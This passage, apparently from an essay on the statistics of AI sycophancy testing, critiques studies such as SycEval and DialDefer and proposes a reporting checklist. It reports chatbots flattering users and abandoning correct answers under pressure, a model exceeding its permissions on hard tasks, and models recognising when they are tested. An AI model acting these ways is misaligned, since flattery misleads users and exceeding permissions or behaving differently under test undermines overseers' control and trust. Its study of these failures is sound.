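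Fanous and colleagues tested these replies as though they were independent, but the replies form about 3,840 chains of four, all about the same 1,000 questions. The 5.8-point gap between Gemini and ChatGPT would probably still be significant after correcting for this. If the three models contributed similar numbers of replies, the pooled standard error of the gap is about 1 point, and it would only double to about 2 points even if all four replies in every chain were identical. The models also faced the same questions, so much of the variation between questions cancels when they are compared.

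The ranking is also doubtful because a model's total depends on how often it was wrong to begin with. The total counts both what Fanous and colleagues call progressive sycophancy, where the model moves from a wrong answer to the right one (43.52% of replies), and regressive sycophancy, where it abandons a right answer (14.66%). Suppose two models both accept a correction 80% of the time and abandon a right answer 25% of the time. If one starts wrong on 60% of questions and the other on 50%, their totals are 58% and 52.5%. These two hypothetical models respond to objections identically, yet their totals differ by nearly as much as those of Gemini and ChatGPT.

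The regressive rate is the more useful figure, but it relies on an LLM judge that the researchers checked against 20 human labels per data set. Even if the judge agreed with all 20 labels, its error rate could be as high as 14%, which is about the size of the regressive rate.

In SycEval's best-known comparison, models gave way more often when the objection came before their answer (61.75%) than when it came afterwards (56.52%). Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that the two objections also differ in content. An objection that comes first has to name an alternative answer, because the model has not yet given an answer to object to. At the two weakest of the four objection strengths, the later objection only tells the model that it is wrong.

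They added the missing condition, in which a later objection also names an answer, and measured how often the model's final answer was the one the user had asserted.

| Model and format | Effect of naming an answer | Effect of objecting first, with an answer named both times |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 points | −14.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
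| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free text | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free text | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

The timing effect reversed in three of the five conditions. These conditions cover only three small models, and two of them showed the reversal. For Qwen2.5-3B, the separate rates for questions it first got right and those it first got wrong imply a timing effect closer to −7 points than −14.3.

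The evidence about naming an answer is stronger. In Llama's free-text test, naming an answer raised the rate by 49.5 and 47.5 points at the two lowest strengths. The effect almost disappeared at the two highest, where SycEval's own script already names an answer both times. Four annotators labelled 48 of the free-text replies, and the judge agreed with their majority (kappa 0.70) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.63).

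Gupta and colleagues could not test SycEval's three commercial models, so the true effect of timing in those models is unknown.

An instruction that exists only to make grading easier can cause a similar problem. On the same 36 questions, moving the request to reply with a single letter from the user's objection to the original question raised Qwen2.5-3B's rate of giving in by 19.0 points and lowered Qwen3-4B's by 7.8. The two changes differed significantly (p = 0.0059), although the wording also changed slightly. A test that puts this request in the same place for every model can therefore favour one of them by accident.

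SycEval supports the more modest claim that three widely used models often changed their answers when a scripted user objected, usually towards the right answer.

### Thousands of questions but only a few models

Yang and colleagues later reused SycEval's script to study when in training sycophancy arises. They reported only regressive changes, which avoids the problem with the total. Many researchers blame preference training, which teaches a model to produce responses that people prefer. This stage follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example conversations.

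Across the three tests and three model families described earlier, they report that preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The next table shows all nine changes, in percentage points.

| Model | Reverses a correct answer | Agrees with the user's opinion | Protects the user's self-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | −5.4 | 0.0 | −2.4 |
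| OLMo 3 7B | +3.3 | +2.2 | +4.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | −5.8 | +7.2 | −0.8 |

The nine comparisons are not independent, because each family went through preference training only once. OLMo's score rose on all three tests, while SmolLM3's rose on none. Averaging within each family gives changes of −2.6, +3.2 and +0.2 points. If these are three observations from a wider population of training procedures, the 95% interval for the average change is about −7 to +7 points. The study therefore can't establish whether preference training usually increases or reduces sycophancy.

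An earlier change was large enough to detect even with three families. Scores for protecting the user's self-image rose by 27 to 35 points between the base model and the end of supervised fine-tuning, and the same calculation gives an interval of 21 to 42 points. Some of that rise may be due to the base models receiving a different prompt format. In addition, language models assigned the scores, and the main text reports no human check of them.

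The study's claim that fine-tuned models already had at least 85% of the final model's sycophancy is weaker than it looks, because it measures sycophancy from zero. The 85% is the lowest ratio and comes from OLMo's opinion test, on which the model scored 79.6% after fine-tuning and 93.5% at the end of training. The neutral score on that test is 50%, so fine-tuning accounts for 29.6 of the 43.5 points above neutral, or 68%. Most of the remaining rise came from a final stage that rewards verifiably correct answers, not from preference training.

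The evidence supports the claim that these three models were already highly sycophantic before preference training. It doesn't rule out preference training as a cause of sycophancy in general, partly because other models generated much of the fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues point out that those models had been through preference training themselves.

*DialDefer* (Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026) also has far more questions than models, but one of its findings holds up well. The study gave four language models the same claims in two forms, asking them to judge either whether a statement was correct or whether a speaker who had made the statement was correct. It used 3,244 items from nine existing tests and a collection of Reddit conversations.

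The published score adds the rise in agreement on correct claims to the rise on incorrect ones. For Qwen-2.5-7B these were 15.8 and 18.0 points, for a total of 33.8. The model's accuracy hardly changed, because agreeing more often helped on correct claims and hurt on incorrect ones. Halving the score gives the average change in how often a model agrees. The largest published figure, about 87 points for Gemma-3-12B on the Reddit conversations, is therefore an average rise of about 43 points.

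Swapping the labels "correct" and "incorrect" on any pair of claims leaves the score unchanged, a useful property that the researchers do not mention. In the Reddit conversations, the reference answer is the verdict of the most popular reply, turned round to apply to the other person in the dispute. Mistakes in those verdicts would therefore affect the accuracy figures but not the score. The models' answers were also simple verdicts, so the main result did not depend on an LLM judge.

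Across all the items, the four models scored −1.1, 9.0, 29.5 and 33.8. Treating them as a sample of language models gives an average of 18 with a 95% interval from −9 to 44, so the overall effect might not extend to other models. On the 280 Reddit conversations, the scores were 31, 58, 69 and 86, and the interval was 24 to 98. Two of the four are related OpenAI models, so this interval may be too narrow. Still, the effect was large and positive in all four models, which is good evidence that attributing a judgement to a person makes models more likely to agree with it in disputes of this kind.

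Two further conclusions have much less support. Rabbani and colleagues suggest that realistic conversations amplify the effect two to four times, but only one of their data sets was realistic, and it also differed from the others in length and subject. They also suggest that models disagree less readily with people than with AI, but this is based on a 17.7-point difference in one model, GPT-4o-mini, on one test. The version published in July 2026 adds a fifth model and reports an average shift of 15.9 points, ignoring direction. The extra model helps, but the small number of models is still the main limit on any general claim.

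### Nine personas and a narrow claim

A small study can be more trustworthy than a large one if it claims less. *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues) tested whether a chatbot endorses a user's unsupported beliefs less if it receives periodic grounding prompts. Nine simulated personas each held three 12-turn conversations, one with these prompts, one with a single safety instruction and one with neither. Two language models scored each of the 27 conversations as a whole, on a scale from −1 to 4.

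Periodic grounding lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% interval 0.32 to 0.73, p = 0.0078). If grounding made no difference, each persona's score would be equally likely to go up or down, so nine personas would give 2⁹ = 512 equally likely combinations of signs. The p-value corresponds to 4 of these combinations producing an average difference at least as large as the observed one. The calculation uses one difference per persona rather than the 27 conversations or 324 turns. It also avoids the bootstrap, whose intervals are often too narrow with so few clusters.

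Liu and colleagues removed the intervention prompts before scoring to hide the policy from the judges. But a simple classifier could still identify the policy from the chatbot's words 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% by guessing. The scores may therefore partly reflect a difference in style. The paper discloses this, and its evidence supports its claim that grounding lowered automated scores in a set of synthetic stress tests. It does not claim that grounding would protect real users.

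The number of scores in these five studies gives little idea of how far each can generalise.

| Study | Data | What limits the main claim | Human check of the scoring | Plan or fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* study, reanalysed by Gallo and colleagues | 225,000 answers | 10 universities per tier | Not needed | Reanalysis of existing data |
| SycEval | 15,345 replies | 1,000 questions, 3 models | 20 labels per data set | None reported |
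| Yang and colleagues | Over 10,000 prompts per model | 3 model families | None in the main text | None reported |
| DialDefer | 3,244 items per model | 4 models, 1 realistic data set | Not needed for the main result | No plan reported, but a second kind of data |
| Liu and colleagues' pilot | 27 conversations | 9 personas | Automated judges only | Separates its primary comparison from an exploratory one |

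### A failure that better error bars would have missed

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of what went wrong, reports that the standard tests had looked good and that the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

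None of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. The trial measured whether users liked the model, and flattery can make people like a model more. A larger trial would have narrowed the interval around a favourable result, and a fresh sample of users would probably have confirmed that result. Clustering by user or registering the analysis in advance would not have made up for the missing measurement either.

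OpenAI also had few published tests it could use. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), which introduced SYCON Bench, cites the withdrawal as a reason for its work and argues that earlier tests covered only factual questions in a single turn. Such tests could miss a model's tendency to praise reckless plans.

According to OpenAI, the update added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The release trial and part of the training therefore relied on much the same thing, user approval. The testers' unease was the only evidence that didn't. It had no sample size or p-value, but it was a reason to define a new metric and delay the release until someone had measured it.

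### Which system did the researchers test?

An accurate measurement can still describe a different system from the one people use. In November 2026, NPR reported on a test of how seven chatbots answered questions about voting, run for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. About a third of Claude's answers in October were wrong or outdated. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the public website.

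The dispute is about which error rate to estimate. A developer building a voting guide on Claude needs the rate for the developer interface, while a voter needs the rate for the website. The researchers could settle this by asking both the same questions on the same day and publishing the difference in error rates with an uncertainty interval, since "comparable" is hard to interpret without one.

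A study may need to report which safety filters were active as well as the full model name. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety tests, says that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has additional classifiers that screen for harmful content. These classifiers could make the failure rate lower on Fable than on Mythos, so a rate measured on one may not apply to the other.

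### Direction, size, ranking and absence of harm

AI developers publish their own safety test results for new models in system cards. The summaries in these cards contain four kinds of claim, and the checks affect each kind differently.

A claim about direction, that one system does more of something than another, usually survives these checks if the difference is large and the comparison is fair. Anthropic's summary of its Claude Sonnet 5 tests describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, with a reservation about "wet blanket" responses. The reservation matters because several chatbots in the FIGS tests became less sycophantic by becoming colder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as "significantly safer" than GPT-5.6 Sol on challenging requests from real use and from testers who tried to provoke failures. Because this claim gives only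 a direction, and only for deliberately hard cases, readers cannot convert it into a failure rate for ordinary conversations.

The direction of an effect is less certain when the effect is small, as with the universities, or when the two conditions differ in more than one way, as in SycEval's timing comparison.

Claims about the size of a difference need more support than claims about its direction, because every choice in the test affects the number. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in the released product, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. The sentence reporting these figures omits the number of cases and whether Astra had safeguards. If the conditions matched, 20 independent scenarios would have been enough to establish the direction.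 Showing that the true reduction is close to 48 percentage points rather than 35 would take many more.

Rankings are weaker still, since they combine the errors of every system and often depend on small gaps. Language models supplied all the ratings in Yu and Rau's ranking of ten models, and they could share a preference for the winner's style. The study also found more sycophancy in personal conflicts than in conflicts at work (p = 0.023). This finding has a sounder statistical basis, because the degrees of freedom indicate that the test counted scenarios, rather than individual ratings, as observations.

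Saying that two models are tied is also a claim about their ranking. Anthropic calls Claude Mythos 5 "roughly comparable" to Claude Opus 4.8 in behavioural tests. That is a fair summary for a general reader, but checking it would require an equivalence margin.

The checks most weaken claims that a model does no harm. With 20 independent scenarios, GPT-6 Astra's observed rate of 0% would be compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. Even a very large test could understate the true rate if Astra's training included similar scenarios, because the test would not be a proper hold-out set. The same could happen if Astra recognised the test and behaved better than it would in real use.

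OpenAI addressed both points six days after publication. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that the company clarified which alignment tests it had built after training and how one of them related to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also warned that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and told readers to weigh the results alongside the remaining failures, the limits of its monitoring and the evidence that the model can tell when it is being tested. Readers who saw only the 0% in the launch announcement would have missed these clarifications and warnings.

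## What should a publication checklist require?

Readers can judge a published failure rate only if they know how many scenarios it is based on, which system the researchers tested and how they scored the conversations. Several groups have published guidance on what to disclose, but most of it covers models and prompts thoroughly and statistics only briefly.

### Existing guidance

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues) presents GUIDE-LLM, a 14-item checklist for research that uses or studies language models. Authors who complete it report the exact model version, how they accessed the model, whether it kept memories between sessions, the full prompts, and how people validated the outputs. No item covers statistical inference. The closest is an item on model settings, which includes the number of runs alongside temperature.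 The invented study of false claims could satisfy all 14 items even if its analysis treated the 4,000 scores as independent.

GUIDE-LLM came out of a Delphi study, in which experts vote on proposed items over several rounds. A panel of 68 rated the first draft, 80 voted on the revision, and an item needed more than two thirds of the votes. Conversation transcripts, comparisons with other models and the risk that test material had leaked into training data are all optional items. Making transcripts optional may suit behavioural science as a whole, where a model might only have sorted survey answers, but in a sycophancy study they are the raw data, and nobody else can rescore the conversations without them.

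Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, cover a narrower field with CHART, a checklist of 12 items and 39 subitems for studies of chatbots that summarise medical evidence or give health advice. They first reviewed 137 such studies and found that fewer than 40% reported basics such as the date of the queries, the number of chat sessions or the number of prompts.

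Unlike GUIDE-LLM, CHART has items for sample size, data analysis and the study protocol. Its panel wanted the sample size to include the number of independent responses. That is the right quantity, but authors who believe every reply is independent will report the number of replies. Reporting counts at each level is safer, because readers can then decide what is independent.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) doubt that another form would help. They built a system that gathers what developers and evaluators have already published and flags what is missing. In about 102,000 results, 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. But a system that reads published documents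 can't recover what researchers decided before a test, so Reuel and colleagues leave those commitments to pre-registration.

Government bodies have concentrated on what models can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of voluntary practices, NIST AI 800-2, and invited comments until 31 March 2026. The draft focuses on capabilities but says that many of its practices also apply to other behaviour.

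In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice*, which builds on that draft. *Best Practice* excludes "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it doesn't cover sycophancy tests. It also excludes the interpretation of results. It still usefully recommends that evaluators check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, and that when they refine prompts or scoring rules, they record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

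Canada's industry department, ISED, does cover interpretation in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post in a series from the same network. ISED wants confidence intervals in almost all evaluations, giving the example of 83 correct answers out of 100, with an interval from 74% to 89%. The example treats the questions as independent, and the post does not discuss clusters.

ISED also warns that models scoring 83 and 87 may not really differ, because their intervals overlap. The caution is sensible, but overlap is a poor test when both models are tested on the same items. In the earlier example of two chatbots that gave in on 60 and 44 of the same 200 scenarios, the separate intervals overlapped (23.6% to 36.4% and 16.3% to 27.7%), yet the paired difference was significant.

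None of these documents makes authors say which observations are independent and why, although Schessl's five items do deal with clustering.

### Expert consensus

The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes a broader attempt at agreement called Evals-Consensus, a pre-registered Delphi project with participants from government, universities, industry and evaluation practice. By June the project had issued its first guidance, according to the *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), along with a public statement signed by individuals and organisations. The guidance recommends shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations.

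A Delphi vote measures expert opinion, not whether a practice prevents errors. Voting also tends to remove items that are valuable for some studies but irrelevant or burdensome for others. Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge that some important but context-specific items may have missed the voting threshold, and that their author group overlapped with the panel. A checklist for one kind of study can be stricter than one that has to suit a whole discipline.

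### Do checklists work in medicine?

Medicine has used reporting checklists for three decades, and they seem to help modestly. A Cochrane review by Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) compared trials in journals that endorsed the CONSORT checklist with trials in journals that did not. Reporting looked more complete in the endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were significant. In the largest of these, 45% of papers in endorsing journals adequately described how researchers had concealed the next patient's treatment group from the people enrolling patients, against 22% elsewhere. Journals that endorse CONSORT may be better in other ways, and few of the underlying comparisons adjusted for that.

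The results of a randomised trial were less encouraging. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) assigned 1,689 animal-research manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* either to the usual process or to one in which authors also had to complete the ARRIVE checklist. No manuscript in either group complied fully. Reporting improved on only one subitem, how the animals were kept, from 52% to 74%.

The *Nature* journals had more success with a checklist they introduced in 2013. In a 2019 comparison, the NPQIP Collaborative Group checked whether papers on live animals reported randomisation, blinding, exclusions and sample-size calculations. The share that reported all four where relevant rose from zero to about one in six, but hardly changed among similar papers from other publishers. Stricter enforcement by editors may explain the contrast with *PLOS ONE*, though the *Nature* comparison was not randomised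 and other things may have changed too.

All three studies measured what papers disclosed, so they can't show whether checklists led researchers to run better experiments. By the time a journal sends its checklist, it is too late to recruit more users or write more scenarios. A checklist is more likely to change how researchers run a study if they see it while they can still act on it. This is why Kelly and colleagues intend their guidelines for randomised trials to be used first as a checklist before the study and later as a rubric for reviewers.

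### Items every study needs

The checklist below draws on the published guidance and the errors described in earlier sections. No standards body has adopted it, and nobody has tested whether it improves papers. Its first 12 items apply to any study that reports a rate, a difference or a ranking.

| Item | What to report | Adequate answer | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | The estimand: behaviour, population, system, comparison and summary number | Two teams given the definition would calculate the same quantity | A metric that doesn't match the claim |
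| 2. System | Version, settings, safety filters, access route and dates | Distinguishes the public website from the developer interface | A result from a different product |
| 3. Sampling | Source of scenarios or conversations, selection rule and exclusions | Another team could follow the rule; each exclusion has a reason and a count | Hard or hand-picked cases presented as typical |
| 4. Users | Real or simulated; recruitment, or model and full prompt | Shows how often a simulator broke its instructions with each chatbot | Unequal or unrealistic pressure |
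| 5. Counts | Users, personas, scenarios, conversations, turns and repeated runs | A number at every level, for each chatbot | Pseudoreplication |
| 6. Clusters | The unit treated as independent | The highest level sampled or assigned, with a reason | Intervals of the wrong width |
| 7. Uncertainty | An interval for each main result, and the method | For a comparison, an interval for the difference itself | Chance gaps read as real ones |
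| 8. Scoring | Judge version, prompt and threshold, and human labels | A table of labels against verdicts for a random sample from every chatbot | Judge error, including favouritism |
| 9. Analyses tried | Metrics, judges, prompts and tests, published or not | A total, including discarded versions | Selective reporting |
| 10. Data | Transcripts, verdicts and code, or a substitute | An outsider can recalculate the main interval | Mistakes in scoring and analysis |
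| 11. Interests | Funding, free access and control over publication | Names anyone who could change, delay or block the paper | Undisclosed pressure on the result |
| 12. Limits | Users, systems and settings that the result does not cover | Rules out at least one tempting generalisation | Overclaiming |

The counts are the easiest item to report and perhaps the most useful. A reader who knows them can work out a worst case by treating each cluster as a single observation, even if the paper's own interval is wrong. If the result still holds in that worst case, the choice of clustering method hardly matters.

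Scoring takes the most work. The Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* describes an analysis of 284 papers on long-form text generation. More than half did not report whether their human reviewers agreed with each other, and fewer than a third explained how they resolved disagreements. It also describes an experiment in which crowdworkers who saw a model's suggested label shifted their own labels towards it, which later made the model look more accurate. Annotators should therefore label conversations before they see the judge's verdicts, and the paper should confirm that they did.

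For the ninth item, Vaccaro suggests that reviewers ask directly how many configurations a team tested. An honest answer such as "about 40, not all logged" is more useful than no answer, because readers then know to treat a p-value of 0.03 as a lead to follow up.

The item on interests draws partly on *Audit Cards* (2025), which proposes that AI audits include the context readers need to interpret them. The six features it lists include the auditor's identity, the resources the auditor could use and the integrity of the process. An outside team with free access may have had to let the developer review the paper, which readers couldn't tell from the methods section.

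If a study reports only that a chatbot *can* do something, such as recommend a lethal dose, and not how often it does so, it needs only to name the system, include the transcript and state the limits of the claim.

### Items for confirmatory and deployment claims

A confirmatory claim is a claim that a study tested a hypothesis rather than found a pattern. A deployment claim is one that people will use to decide whether to release or buy a system. Both need three more checklist items.

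| Item | What to report | Adequate answer | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13. Plan | Location and date of the plan, and every deviation | Outsiders can verify that it came before the results; planned and revised analyses both appear | Analysis chosen for its result |
| 14. Fresh data | Which conversations suggested the hypothesis and which tested it | No overlap at the highest level of clustering; number of times the test data were used | Inflated findings and leakage |
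| 15. Decision threshold | The smallest difference, or highest failure rate, that would change the decision | Set in advance, with the chance of detecting it | "No significant difference" read as "safe" |

Exploratory studies don't have to meet these standards. A team reading its first hundred transcripts does not yet know what to predict, so a compulsory plan would be either vague or false. The team should still say that it had no plan. Vaccaro recommends at least disclosing this and justifying it.

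The three items are also the ones that researchers can't add afterwards. Researchers who forgot to report the number of scenarios can look it up, but they can't preregister a plan once the study has begun. Journals and developers that want confirmatory evidence have to say so before then.

Under the fresh-data item, only teams that found their hypothesis by exploring their data have to collect new conversations. A team that made its plan before it had any data does not need a hold-out set.

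Deployment claims also make some of the core items harder to satisfy. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot needs results for the version and filters it will ship, from a mix of conversations like those its users have. An exploratory study may test whichever version is convenient, as long as it reports that choice.

### A completed example

Suppose a team carries out the earlier plan to test whether chatbot A gives in to false medical claims more often than chatbot B. The team's completed checklist might look like this.

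| Item | The study's answer | Adequate? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | A's rate minus B's; share of English conversations with at least one endorsement when an adult repeats a false claim about a medicine in five messages | Yes |
| 2. System | Dated versions through the developer interface, 3 to 9 June; default temperature, no memory, no added filters | Yes |
| 3. Sampling | 100 claims drawn at random from 600 written by pharmacists; seven technical failures rerun, none dropped; refusals count as holding firm | Yes |
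| 4. Users | One simulated user, full prompt given; it dropped its claim in 4% of checked conversations with A and 5% with B | Yes |
| 5. Counts | 100 claims, 10 conversations per claim with each chatbot, 2,000 conversations, 10,000 replies | Yes |
| 6. Clusters | The false claim, because the team sampled claims | Yes |
| 7. Uncertainty | A 17.4%, B 12.2%; difference 5.2 points (95% interval 1.5 to 8.9), paired and clustered by claim | Yes |
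| 8. Scoring | Judge version and prompt given; two people labelled 200 random conversations with A before seeing the verdicts, and none with B | **No** |
| 9. Analyses tried | One primary and four secondary tests; six judge prompts tried in a pilot on 20 other claims | Yes |
| 10. Data | All transcripts, verdicts and code public; the 480 unused claims stay private | Yes |
| 11. Interests | University funding; B's developer gave free access and saw a draft but could not change it | Yes |
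| 12. Limits | Does not cover the public apps, other languages or real users | Yes |
| 13. Plan | Public, dated 1 June; one deviation, no human labels for B, because money ran out | Yes |
| 14. Fresh data | Hypothesis fixed before data collection; pilot claims excluded | Yes |
| 15. Decision threshold | A gap of 3 points; about 82% power if the true rates are 15% and 10%, ignoring judge error | Yes |

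The study fails only on scoring, but this alone undermines its main conclusion. The judge caught 22 of the 28 labelled conversations in which A gave in, and wrongly flagged 12 of the 172 in which A didn't. Correcting both chatbots' rates with these figures gives 14.6% for A and 7.3% for B, which seems to strengthen the result.

Nobody knows whether the judge's error rates on A also apply to B. The judge wrongly flagged 7% of the conversations in which A held firm. If it wrongly flagged only 2% of those in which B held firm, perhaps because B's tone is plainer, B's true rate would be 13.3% and the gap would shrink to about one point. The published interval of 1.5 to 8.9 points does not account for this possibility, so the data support only the claim that this judge flagged A more often than B.

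The team passes item 13 because it disclosed the missing labels as a deviation from its plan. Readers can therefore find the problem, but they still don't have the labels.

Labelling 200 conversations with B would show whether the judge's error rates differ between the chatbots, but it might not be enough to support the finding. If the error rates were the ones just described, combining the human labels with the judge's verdicts would leave a margin of about 5 points either way on the difference, before allowing for clustering. With 400 labels for each chatbot, the margin would be about 4 points.

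A smaller limitation is that, even with a perfect judge, an interval starting at 1.5 points would show that A gives in more often, but not that the gap exceeds 3 points, the team's threshold for a difference that matters. A press release could easily treat these as the same claim.

### Cost

Reuel and colleagues argue that checklists are mentally demanding, repeat work that teams have already done for other documents and have seen little uptake. The first 12 items mostly require facts that a team already has, and software can fill in some of them from the test's logs. The main exception is human labels, which take about 33 hours of work per chatbot if two people each spend five minutes on each of 200 conversations. A company about to release a model to millions of people can easily afford this, but it is a serious expense for a student project.

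ISED recommends matching disclosure to a system's potential impact and risk. Small teams, for whom Carro and colleagues designed PREP-Eval, can also reduce the work required by claiming less. A study that can't afford labels for two chatbots could study one. It should not keep the comparison and leave the checklist item blank.

Cost also can't explain all the information missing today. Reuel and colleagues found that where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, outside parties filled in 16.6% of the reproducibility fields and developers filled in none. Developers know their own settings and usually have more money, so something other than cost must be stopping them.

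### Box-ticking

The *PLOS ONE* trial shows that authors can complete a form without improving their papers. ISED warns that overly rigid approaches to reporting may encourage gaming, and calls for flexible report templates.

A checklist should ask for numbers rather than ticks, which are easier to give out of habit. "Did you account for clustering?" is easy to answer with a yes, whereas "How many independent units are there, and what are they?" takes some thought and gives reviewers something to check. Editors will also find more problems by comparing two randomly chosen items with the data than by confirming that all 15 boxes contain text. Recalculating one interval from public data takes minutes.

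Adding the items into a total would make the problem worse, because the invented study would score 14 out of 15 despite its unsupported headline claim. Kelly and colleagues' rubric avoids this by rating different kinds of validity separately. A trial that omits pre-registration fails on one kind even if its causal reasoning is sound.

Fixed pass marks have a similar weakness, and they are less informative than the table of labels against verdicts. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) proposes minimum levels of agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 for decisions about deployment. Raising the standard with the stakes is sensible, but a team can raise its agreement by labelling easy conversations. Even without that selection, agreement is weak evidence about a rare behaviour. In the medical study with 1.2 million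 trials, a kappa of 0.866 was compatible with true rates of sycophancy from about 4% to 17%.

### Privacy

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and removing their names may not hide who they are. Requiring every study to publish its transcripts would rule out research on the conversations where sycophancy may do the most harm.

The tenth item therefore allows a substitute, and the right one depends on what outsiders need to check. A table with one row per reply, containing the score and coded identifiers for the conversation, user and scenario, is enough to recalculate any clustered interval, but not to check whether the judge was right. For that, a second team has to read at least a sample of the text, under a confidentiality agreement or inside the organisation that holds it. If there are very few users, even the coded table can be risky, because someone who knows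 that a friend took part might recognise them from the number and length of their conversations.

Researchers also need to restrict access to some simulated conversations, either because they contain dangerous information or because later models could train on them if they were published. ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may need every detail to fix a fault. Researchers can give each a different version. ISED suggests that the public version describe how the data set was made and validated, and include summary information and perhaps invented examples. A sycophancy study could also publish the random selection of scenarios suggested earlier for detecting leakage, so that readers can see what the test is like.
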